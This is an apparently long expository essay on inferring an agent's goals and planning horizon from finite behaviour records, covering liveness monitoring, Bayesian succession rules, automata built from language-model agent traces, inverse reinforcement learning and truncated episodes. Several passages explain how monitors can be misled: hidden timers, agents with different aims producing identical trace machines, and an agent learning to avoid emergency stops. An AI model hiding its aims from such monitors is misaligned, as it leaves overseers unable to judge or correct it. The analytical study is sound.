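An observer who can restart the system needs to know even less. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) shows that, in a finite chain, restarts can produce a run satisfying any LTL property that holds with positive probability. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) extends this to observers who can't see the full state. For GF water, the observer only needs to see whether the robot is watering.

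After the nth restart, Esparza and Grande's strategy runs the system in blocks of 2n steps. At the end of each block, it checks the second half of the run so far, and restarts if that half contains no watering. After four restarts, for example, it checks at steps 8, 16, 24 and so on. With probability 1 the restarts eventually stop and the last run waters infinitely often, but the observer never knows which restart was the last. They suggest that in practice the observer take the current run as a candidate if the last restart was a long time ago. The strategy doesn't provide a level of confidence in that candidate.

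### The probability that a streak never ends

Fischer avoids assigning a probability to the verdict itself because that would require a prior distribution over chains, and engineers design systems rather than drawing them at random. A Bayesian observer accepts such a prior. Suppose that after each three-step cycle, the robot either continues with another or stops for good, and that the chance θ of continuing is always the same. Laplace's prior treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n continuations, the probability of at least m more is then

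(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Given the three continuations in the recording, this rule puts the probability of a fourth at 4/5, of at least four more at 1/2, and of at least 100 more at about 0.04. The probability of at least m more approaches 0 as m grows, so the rule assigns probability 1 to the robot eventually stopping. A longer record doesn't change this. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated that after 100 successes the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being successes. De Morgan accepted the mathematics but regarded such probabilities as minimums, which other knowledge could raise.

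The rule always gives endless continuation a probability of zero, because a uniform prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly 1 and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Wrinch and Jeffreys solved this problem in 1921 by giving a general law its own positive prior probability.

If the robot always continues, the probability of n continuations is 1. Under the uniform prior, that probability is the average of θⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). The Bayes factor in favor of "always continues" is therefore n + 1. If an observer gives "always continues" a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, then after 99 continuations the odds are 100 to 9, a probability of about 0.92. After the three continuations in the recording, the probability is about 0.31.

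This result depends on the prior for θ under the alternative. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors that favor values of θ close to 1, set by a parameter α, for which the Bayes factor is n/α + 1. With α = 99, the same 99 continuations only double the odds and raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.18. As with a very small p_min, an alternative under which the robot rarely stops is hard to distinguish from the hypothesis that it never does.

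Worse, some alternatives fit the record perfectly. Suppose the observer gives a prior probability of 0.1 to "always continues", 0.1 to "stops after 1,000 cycles" and 0.8 to Laplace's model. After 99 continuations, each of the first two has a probability of about 0.48. The evidence has nearly eliminated Laplace's model but hasn't changed the odds between the endless robot and the one that stops after 1,000 cycles.

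*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses a famous problem of this kind. Every emerald found before 2020 fits both "all emeralds are green" and "emeralds found until 2020 are green, and later ones are blue", so the prior alone determines which hypothesis is more probable.

*Solomonoff induction* is an idealized method with a prior that covers every computable pattern and gives more weight to shorter programs. The prior therefore includes robots that stop after any given number of cycles. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which, like the hypothesis that a robot never stops, rules out any exception. If the hypothesis is true and the observations come from a computable process, the probability the method assigns to it approaches 1, but more slowly than any computable rate.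 A program that stops the robot after 10¹⁰⁰ cycles is only slightly longer than one that never stops it, and no observer will live long enough to tell them apart.

### Memory, counters and calendars

These assumptions are reasonable for a simple device that reacts only to what the camera records. If a robot has a hidden timer, though, Fischer's monitor can assign high confidence to a false conclusion. Suppose the robot waters every third step until its timer stops it for good after the 1,000th watering. The camera records the same three states throughout, so with p_min = 0.01 the confidence in GF water is about 23,000 at step 3,000, just after the last watering. The formula is correct, but the recorded states don't form a Markov chain, because the next step also depends on the timer.

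If the observer could see the timer, every state up to the last watering would be new, since the count changes with each cycle. The monitor would then output "?" until the robot had stopped and its state began to repeat, at which point it would switch to "false". Seeing the whole state would replace a definite but wrong verdict with an inconclusive one, but the observer still couldn't predict when the robot would stop.

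A counter with no upper limit gives a system infinitely many states. As Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues explain, such a system can violate a liveness condition without ever entering a loop, so the repeated-state argument no longer works. For example, a robot that doubles its waiting time after each watering waters infinitely often but never returns to the same internal state. Fischer leaves unbounded counters and hidden states to future work.

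Calendar dates cause a similar problem. A robot that stops on 1 October isn't a closed system unless its state includes the date, but including the date means that no state ever repeats. A deadline helps only when the observer knows which dates affect the robot's behavior.

Whether an observer can detect something hidden depends on its visible effects. Bollig compares two systems with hidden errors, assuming the observer knows how both work. In one, the error leaves no visible sign, so the observer can never detect it. In the other, the error always produces a signal later, so the observer will eventually detect it. The delay may have no upper limit, however, so an observer who hasn't yet seen the signal can't rule out the error.

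### Reconstructing the machine from agent traces

An observer can try to reconstruct the machine that produced a record instead of assuming what kind it was. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step with tools such as search or a code editor. They reduced each message in an agent's record to an activity label, such as "search" or "edit", and built a finite-state machine from the sequences of labels.

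The method arranges the sequences in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge, then merges all points that follow the same activity into one state. In the trace "search", "edit", "search", "execute", the two searches become one state, which creates a loop between searching and editing. The resulting machine allows an agent to repeat this loop forever, although the observed agent went round it only once.

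Across twelve datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. On new traces, they followed at least 99.7 percent of the steps on average before reaching one they didn't allow. But on the eight real datasets that recorded outcomes, they rejected all randomly generated sequences and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled real sequences.

The machines describe which activities follow one another, not how the agents work. Cho and colleagues note that by Gold's theorem, positive examples alone can't identify the machine that generated them. Applied to the watering robot, their method would produce a start state, an idle state and a watering state. The robot could idle again or water from the idle state, but could only idle from the watering state. This machine fits the recording, but its states record only the last activity, so it loses the three-step rhythm. It also fits a robot that waters every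 second step and one that never waters.

They also calculate how many traces are enough to find every transition. If each of the 51 transitions in one dataset, from the coding agent SWE-agent, appears in at least 1 percent of traces, 693 independent traces will reveal all of them with probability at least 95 percent. This guarantee also requires a minimum probability, so rarer transitions may be missed. The method also deletes transitions that occur only once in a dataset, unless they are the only way out of a state. This removes noise, but it can also remove a rare exit from a loop, which an observer would need to know about to predict whether the agent will ever stop.

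In a test with four language models on customer-service tasks, a single machine built from all their traces could follow every model's traces completely. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine's structure more than the choice of model does. If so, two models with different long-term aims could produce the same machine.

In Cho and colleagues' tests, whether the machine could follow a run barely predicted failure. The frequencies of states and transitions were more informative. A program trained on features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were could, in the best case, rank a failing run above a successful one 94 percent of the time.

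They also built a simple monitor that treats frequent cycling between states as a warning sign. On SWE-agent runs, its warnings came 32 percent of the way through on average, and 86 percent of the runs it flagged failed, only slightly more than the 84 percent failure rate across all runs. Still, the monitor's premise is a reason not to infer endless goals from loops, since an agent that keeps searching and editing may simply be stuck.

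## Inferring rewards when the planning horizon is unknown

A machine reconstructed from traces predicts what an agent does next but doesn't identify the agent's goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the goal by assuming that the agent chooses its actions to collect as much discounted reward as it can. The observer looks for a reward function (a number for every combination of state and action) that would explain the recorded behavior. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

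Any reward function that produces good routes is enough for recommending routes. The watering robot's observer has a harder task, because two reward functions can both fit everything the robot has done but predict different behavior once circumstances change. The observer also doesn't know how far ahead the robot plans. IRL represents this horizon with the discount factor γ, which most methods assume is known.

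### One habit, three rewards

Most of the results below concern agents that choose by the *softmax* rule. Such an agent values an action at its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to, and it picks more valuable actions more often. On the scale used here, if one of two actions is worth 2.2 more than the other, the agent picks it nine times out of ten. Economists have used the same formula since the 1980s in *dynamic discrete choice* models. Rawat and Rust explain that the agent in IRL actually randomizes, while the agent in the economists' models always takes the best action and looks random only because the observer can't see everything that affects its reward.

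A little randomness in the agent's choices helps the observer, because the frequencies of its actions show how much better one action is than another. If the agent always takes the best action, a reward of zero for everything fits any observed behavior, since it makes all actions equally good.

Even with randomness, the reward stays ambiguous. Suppose watering always leaves the soil wet at the next step and idling always leaves it dry. A long recording shows that the robot waters dry soil 90 percent of the time and wet soil 10 percent of the time. If γ is 0.9, each of the three reward functions in the table produces exactly this behavior.

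| | Immediate | Delayed | Idling fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for watering dry soil | 2.20 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Reward for idling on dry soil | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for watering wet soil | 0 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| Reward for idling on wet soil | 2.20 | 4.64 | 0 |
| How often it waters dry soil | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, if a sprinkler wets the soil anyway | 90% | 50% | 98% |

Under the immediate reward, the robot waters dry soil because it gets a reward for doing so at once. Under the delayed reward, no action on dry soil earns a reward, and the robot waters to reach the wet state, where it gets a reward for idling. The last row shows what happens if somebody installs a sprinkler that leaves the soil wet at the next step whatever the robot does. The robot with the immediate reward still waters dry soil, while the robot with the delayed reward is now indifferent between watering and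 idling there.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable. Choose any number v(s) for each state s. Exactly one reward function f then gives the states those values and leads to the recorded behavior:

f(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the recorded frequency of action a in state s. In the immediate column, both states have the same value. The wet state is worth 2.44 more than the dry one in the delayed column and 2.20 less in the third column. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers, but the behavior supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, so n numbers, one per state, remain undetermined however long the recording is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise says that behavior identifies the reward only up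 to a "potential" that depends on the state.

The usual remedy is to add a convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, which is the convention used in the third column. This is reasonable if a reward of zero is plausible for the reference action, such as leaving a shop without buying, but it is arbitrary for the robot. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that such a convention can affect predictions about new circumstances even though no data on past choices can refute it. In the sprinkler row, the convention produces a prediction of 98 percent.

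In some methods, the choice of horizon is harder to see. Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy approach to IRL in effect treats every state as equally valuable, and so tacitly assumes a *myopic* demonstrator, one that ignores the future. Applying that assumption to the robot gives the answer in the immediate column. An observer who then reported that the robot waters for the sake of watering would be repeating an assumption of the method.

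### Impatience or a low valuation?

So far the observer has known γ. To see what changes without it, suppose the robot can pick a ripe strawberry now, which is worth 1, or leave the plant alone and pick a larger crop later, which is worth R. It refuses to wait four steps for the larger crop but agrees to wait one step. An agent that always takes the better option behaves this way exactly when

γ⁴R < 1 < γR

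If the observer knows that R is 3, the refusal shows that γ is below 0.76 and the acceptance shows that it is above 0.33, so the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is between 1.5 and 4.2 steps. If R is unknown, every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with both choices, provided R is between 1/γ and 1/γ⁴.

| γ | Effective horizon | Values of R that fit both choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 steps | 10 to 10,000 |
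| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2 to 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.11 to 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.01 to 1.04 |

An observer learns even less from the refusal alone. A robot with γ = 0.7 that values the crop at 3 refuses to wait four steps, and so does an almost perfectly patient robot that values the crop at 0.9. The acceptance rules out the second robot, because R must be above 1, but the robot could still be patient. An observer with a broad prior over R would think impatience more likely, since a patient robot fits both choices only if R falls in a narrow range. How much more likely depends on the prior, and another observer could reasonably start with a different one.

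The watering habit doesn't reveal the planning horizon either. The immediate reward in the first table leads to the same behavior at every discount factor from 0 upwards. Both soil states have the same value under this reward, so the robot's actions don't affect its expected future reward, and a robot that plans a thousand steps ahead acts just like one that considers only the current step.

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the general result in 2002. For any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, some reward function fits the choices exactly, and that function is unique once the observer fixes the reward of a reference action. Abbring and Daljord conclude that, without further restrictions, no data on choices and states could refute the model. They report that researchers usually respond by setting the discount factor to a plausible number such as 0.95, often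 without much economic justification.

### Two known horizons, or a second environment

The sprinkler separated the three rewards, and Cao and colleagues show that such comparisons work in general. Suppose two softmax agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or environments, and the observer knows everything about them except the reward. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both agents, up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect the agents' choices because it changes the value of every option by the same amount.

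The exact condition for "enough" is that the two situations are *value-distinguishing*. Roughly, this means that a change in the reward can leave both agents' behavior the same only if it shifts the values of all states by the same constant. The original soil and the sprinkler meet this condition, and so do two robots on the original soil with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Under the immediate reward, the robot with γ = 0.5 also waters dry soil 90 percent of the time, but under the delayed reward it does so only 82 percent of the time, because it discounts the future wet soil more heavily. If the two situations only just meet the condition, small errors in the measured frequencies can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

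A deadline can take the place of the second agent. If an agent knows that its task ends after T steps, its behavior usually changes as the end approaches, and at the last step only the immediate reward and the final payoff still matter. Cao and colleagues prove that observing this behavior is enough to identify a reward function that stays the same over time, again up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and its possible action sequences differ enough in how they divide the time among the states.

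The first condition fails if the states follow a fixed cycle. An observer could then add c to the reward in one phase and subtract c/γ in the next without changing the agent's behavior. The method also requires many complete runs and knowledge of the final payoff. It relies on the agent's own deadline, which may be unrelated to when the recording stops.

### Several experts with unknown horizons

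Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the observer knows the discount factors in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They consider several experts who share a reward function but look ahead by different amounts. In one example, some intensive care teams take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. They interpret this as the aggressive teams giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

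Yao and colleagues show that if an observer assumes the wrong discount factors for softmax experts, there may be either no reward function that reproduces all the experts' behavior or exactly one, up to a constant. In the first case, the observer at least knows that something is wrong. In the second, the reward function may still be wrong, so finding a unique one that fits perfectly doesn't guarantee that the discount factors are right.

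More experts make the first outcome more likely. With n states and k actions, each additional expert adds nk equations that the reward has to satisfy, but only n unknowns. Yao and colleagues tested small problems, including one in which the experts traded off the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two experts in that problem, they found a reward function that fitted perfectly for every pair of discount factors they tried, and about 40 percent of these functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both in that problem and in the two others, one with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and one with a cliff.

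These checks used the experts' exact policies. An algorithm that works from demonstrations has to accept approximate matches, so more combinations pass. Another of their algorithms, for experts who always take the best action, ranked the experts correctly by patience but didn't recover their discount factors. In the first test problem, it estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1.

An observer with only one robot has no others to compare it with. Three robots of the same model might help, but only if the observer has reason to think they have the same rewards. Otherwise, a robot that won't wait for the large crop may simply get less reward from strawberries than the others do. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both rewards and horizons vary.

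### What economists use instead of a known reward

We could limit the strawberry robot's discount factor because we knew that R was 3. Economists can rarely measure a reward, but they may know that it is the same in two situations that differ in their future consequences. They call this an *exclusion restriction*. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes the typical case as a variable that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. If people respond to such a variable, they must be looking ahead.

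Abbring and Daljord take an example from American prescription-drug insurance. In the data, patients pay 25 percent of additional drug costs when their total for the year is between $275 and $2,510, and the full amount when it is between $2,510 and $5,726. The benefit of filling a prescription is presumably the same at a total of $1,500 as at $2,400. A myopic patient therefore cuts back only after passing $2,510, while a patient who looks ahead starts cutting back earlier.

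Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a restriction on current rewards alone, this kind of evidence narrows the discount factor to a discrete set, which may contain more than one value. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, the same choice probabilities fit discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95, which give effective horizons of 1.5 and 20 steps. They quote a housing study that cites Magnac and Thesmar for the claim that such evidence reveals the discount factor, but Magnac and Thesmar's proof uses a less natural restriction. It requires two states to agree on a quantity that mixes current and future rewards, which is hard to verify in practice.

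This happens because the agent's response to a change in the future depends on the product of how much it cares about the future and how much is at stake there. The stakes themselves depend on the discount factor, so a low discount factor with high stakes can produce the same response as a high discount factor with low stakes. The ambiguity disappears in some simpler problems, such as deciding when to quit something permanently, and a second restriction may eliminate one of the candidate discount factors.

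The theorem is less helpful for questions about endless aims, because it guarantees finitely many candidate discount factors only below some cut-off short of 1. Above the cut-off there could be infinitely many, getting closer and closer to 1, and this is the range where agents with very long horizons are. Abbring and Daljord suggest that researchers can rule out such values on other grounds in many applications. That may be reasonable for people filling prescriptions, but an observer who wants to know whether a robot has an aim with no end date can't start by assuming that its horizon is short.

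Another approach assumes that the reward function follows a formula with a few unknown parameters. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2018 result by Komarova and others that this assumption can identify a single discount factor without any exclusion restriction. They also cite work by Norets and Tang showing that identification depends heavily on knowing the distribution of the hidden influences on choice. If that distribution can be almost anything, every discount factor fits again.

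### Agents that don't discount exponentially

All these results assume that each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor. Experiments suggest that discounting in people and other animals is closer to *hyperbolic*, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some number k. This weight falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

The strawberry robot may discount in this way too. With R = 3, its two choices fit any k between 0.5 and 2. If both options are postponed by ten steps, the robot chooses between 1 after ten steps and 3 after fourteen. An exponential agent that refused to wait before will refuse again, because postponing both options equally doesn't affect its preference. A hyperbolic agent with any k in that range will wait for the 3. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of about one hundredth for a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, but only about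 a trillionth for an exponential agent with γ = 0.76. An observer who fits an exponential curve to choices a few steps apart could therefore greatly underestimate how much the robot values distant outcomes.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the change of preference with a gym example. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With k = 1, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 from going home. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent prefers to go home.

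Such an agent's behavior depends on how it handles the conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and goes home without buying anything. To an observer, the sophisticated agent looks like an exponential agent with the same rewards and a discount factor below about 0.59, or like a patient exponential agent that values the benefits of exercise at less than 17. The resolute agent's behavior also fits a patient exponential agent. Only the naive agent's wasted membership suggests a change of preference, though a mistake or a change of circumstances could also explain it.

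Skalse and Abate define softmax versions of all three agents and ask what an observer with unlimited data could learn from them, assuming the observer knows how the agent discounts. For naive and sophisticated agents, the reward remains ambiguous up to one free number per state, much as in the exponential case. The results are more troubling when the observer wants to use the reward to plan with a different discount function, one that gives the next step a different weight relative to the present. In almost every environment whose episodes have a maximum length, whatever the true reward is, some other reward leads to the same observed behavior but a different policy under the new discounting. A household robot that learned a person's rewards this way and then pursued them more patiently than the person would could therefore do something the person wouldn't want even if they were more patient.

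Skalse and Abate consider only episodic tasks, partly because hyperbolic discount weights can add up to infinity. With such weights, a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does a reward of 2, so comparing totals can't rank them. Their results therefore don't directly cover agents whose task never ends.

Economists often use a simpler model with two parameters, in which an immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward t steps away has weight βδᵗ. β measures a bias towards the present, and δ is an ordinary discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that, without restrictions on the rewards, any pair of values for β and δ fits the choices. Two exclusion restrictions usually narrow the pairs to a finite number. In simulations, however, estimates of the product βδ were quite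 precise, while separate estimates of β and δ were poor.

The product βδ is less useful than δ to an observer interested in long horizons. The product determines how much weight the agent gives the next step relative to the present, while δ determines how quickly the weight shrinks after that. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the product is 0.495 and a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.18. With β = 1 and δ = 0.495, the product is the same, but the weight at 100 steps is practically zero.

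Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals directly. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. An agent's willingness to restrict its own future options, such as by locking away savings, may also be evidence. Such evidence mostly comes from experiments that vary the delays, and behavior recorded without intervening may contain none of it.

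### Why a shorter horizon can fit better

In practice, an observer has few demonstrations and may try several discount factors to see which works best. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best choice is often lower than the expert's true discount factor, γ₀. They call the value used for learning the *effective* discount factor, γ̂.

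Their explanation is overfitting. A learner with a long horizon can explain an action by rewards almost anywhere in the environment, so a handful of demonstrations fits many different policies, including some that go wrong in states the expert never visited. A learner with a short horizon has fewer explanations to choose from. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's is at most

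(2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²) × √(log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + R_max × (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

N is the number of recorded choices, |S| the number of states, R_max the largest possible reward, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. δ is a probability of error, not a discount factor. The first term is the error from limited data, which shrinks as N grows and increases with γ̂. The second is the error from planning with too short a horizon, which disappears when γ̂ reaches γ₀. An intermediate value of γ̂ may therefore be best.

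The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times R_max, close to the maximum possible loss of 100 times R_max. The proof that longer horizons allow more policies also needs a restriction on the rewards. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at γ̂ = 0, which is correct if all the rewards being considered give the same action the highest immediate reward in each state. Without that restriction, Cao and colleagues' formula can be used to find, for any softmax policy, a reward that explains it at γ̂ = 0, even if the agent that produced it was farsighted.

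The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid world, two with a few scattered goals and two in which the reward depended on nearby objects. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. They ran two standard IRL methods with a range of discount factors and counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data. Choosing it by *cross-validation* (learning from 80 percent of the demonstrations and testing on the rest) worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

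The best-fitting value is still not an estimate of the expert's horizon. The expert stayed the same throughout, but the best value started high when data were very scarce, fell as more arrived, and then rose again. An estimate of the expert's horizon should settle on the true value, 0.99, as data accumulate. Cross-validation instead selects the value that best predicts the expert's other choices in the same environment, and a wrong horizon can predict them well if the learned reward compensates for it.

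One of the two methods showed this clearly. With plenty of data, it did well even at very low discount factors, because it could simply match the expert's action in each state. The learned reward then includes the expert's foresight, much as the immediate reward for watering dry soil can stand in for the value of having wet soil later. If γ̂ = 0.5 best predicted the watering robot's behavior from a short recording, the observer would have good reason to use it to predict the next few steps, but this would not be evidence that the robot cares little about the harvest.

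## When the recording stops before the task does

An observer who adds up an agent's rewards has to decide what value to give the steps after the recording ends, whatever the discount factor. That value depends on why the recording ended. *Termination* means the process itself ended, so the agent can receive no more reward. *Truncation* means the observation ended but the process would have continued. LTLf treats every record as finished, and programs that learn rewards have often contained a similar error.

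### What the missing steps are worth

If a recording contains the rewards r₁ to r_T, the value of its first state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T + γᵀ × V

where V is the value of the state in which the recording stops. After termination, V is zero. After truncation, V is whatever the agent would still have earned, and somebody has to estimate it.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, γ is 0.99 and the recording stops after 100 steps. The recorded rewards are worth (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 63. If the run ended there, 63 is the full value. If the robot would have gone on forever, V is 100. Weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, it adds 37, for a total of 100. The gap is wider for states closer to the cut. Ten steps before it, the two values are 9.6 and 100.

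One remedy is to record for longer, and *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for how much longer. In this example, estimating the value of each of the first 100 steps to within 1 takes a recording of 559 steps. The more common remedy is *bootstrapping*, which uses the learner's current estimate of the last state's value as V.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning that reports termination and truncation as separate signals. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them. The paper gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, a driver can cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it is a truncation, the driver should slow down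 as if the race continued. *rl-triton* (2026) makes the same distinction, using a value of zero after termination and requiring a separate value estimate after truncation. It can't use the next state in memory for this estimate, because that state belongs to the next episode.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this choice affects what an agent learns to pursue. In a small grid, one corner was worth 50 and another 20, each move cost 1, and every episode stopped after three steps at most. They trained three agents:

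- The first treated the time limit as a termination but had no information about the time left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
- The second also knew how many steps remained. It headed for the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put.
- The third bootstrapped at the time limit. It headed for the more valuable goal.

An observer who watched the third agent for three steps and assumed its task ended when the recording did might see it accept penalties for moves that could never bring a reward. The same moves make sense if the agent expects to continue.

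Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. A robot that knew its remaining time and had a real deadline instead learned to throw itself forward at the end. A policy trained on short episodes can therefore work over much longer periods.

### Unfinished recordings as censored data

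Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before all the patients have recovered or died. They call such data *right-censored*, meaning that the event had not happened by a known time. This corresponds to what reinforcement learning calls "truncation", a word statisticians usually use when some cases never entered the sample.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, describe two tempting mistakes, discarding the unfinished, or censored, cases and counting the end of observation as the event. Both make the event seem to come too soon. In a simulation with 1,000 patients, about 31 percent of them censored, the true median time was 25. Discarding the censored patients gave 22.1, while the standard Kaplan–Meier method gave 25.1.

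The Kaplan–Meier method uses each case until its recording stops. Suppose four robots are growing plants. The first harvests at step 10, the second has not harvested when its camera fails at step 12, the third harvests at step 20, and the fourth has not harvested when its recording stops at step 30. After step 10, three of the four robots have not harvested. At step 20, only two robots are still being recorded, and one of them harvests. The estimated probability of not harvesting by step 20 is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.375. Discarding the unfinished recordings would give 0, and counting their ends as harvests would give 0.25.

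*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) points out that the naive estimates are too low even when the cut-offs are random. This happens because a late event is more likely than an early one to fall after the cut-off.

Some reinforcement-learning methods now use censoring directly. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier method, *SVL*, which learns how long an agent takes to reach a goal. If each step before the goal costs 1, the value of an action is

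−(P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …)

where Pₜ is the probability that the agent has still not reached the goal at step t. The program learns the *hazard*, the probability of reaching the goal at a given step if the agent has not reached it earlier. A finished run is evidence that the goal came at one particular step. An unfinished run is evidence only that it did not come during the recorded steps.

If the hazard h is the same at every step, the robot that harvested at step 20 contributes a factor of (1 − h)¹⁹h to the likelihood, and the one whose recording stopped at step 30 contributes (1 − h)³⁰. The best estimate of h from all four robots is 2/72, or one harvest every 36 observed steps. Without the unfinished recordings, it would be one every 15 steps. But a constant hazard above zero implies that every robot will eventually harvest, which no recording can show. The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't assume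 a constant hazard, but it gives no estimate for steps after 30.

The earlier method also ignores everything after the agent first reaches the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid trained this way lunged at its target and fell over. They therefore redefined success as staying at the goal for several consecutive steps. For a robot arm pushing a cube, requiring four steps instead of one reduced the estimated probability of leaving the goal after reaching it from nearly 1 to about 0.3.

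The opposite mistake is to treat a real ending as a cut-off. A robot whose plant has died will never harvest fruit from it, however long the recording runs. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplants in which researchers estimated the five-year risk of relapse at 51.5 percent when they treated patients who had died as censored. The estimate fell to 31.6 percent when they counted death as an event that rules out relapse.

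A program can also overestimate safety by assuming that nothing goes wrong after the recording ends. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train robots to reach goals without falling or crashing. Their program picks a random future step, with nearer steps more likely, and checks whether the robot has failed by then. If that step lies beyond the end of the recording and no failure was recorded, the program counts the robot as having survived. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the chosen step almost never lies beyond the limit at the start of an episode, but it does 37 percent of the time when 100 steps remain.

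All these corrections become unreliable when the reason the recording was cut is related to what would have happened next. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, consider a supervisor who presses an emergency stop when a robot does something unacceptable. The stop is informative, though often only slightly. In one example, the supervisor stops a lander that descends too fast near the ground. A lander that learns only to avoid being stopped can land gently or never approach the ground, so an absence of stops doesn't show that it is trying to land.

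### A built-in preference for long or short episodes

The value of the end state can also distort an inferred goal. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the imitator. The imitator's reward increases with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

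Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that these programs implicitly gave no reward after an episode ended. In theory, the agent then stays forever in an *absorbing state*, which the programs valued at zero. If all other rewards are positive, the imitator learns to delay the end of the episode so it can keep collecting them, and if they are all negative, it learns to finish quickly.

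In their example, an expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An imitator steps back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The best possible discriminator between the two assigns D = 1/2 to the first move and D = 2/3 to the last. With the positive formula, these moves earn rewards of 0.69 and 1.10, and stepping back earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the imitator earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

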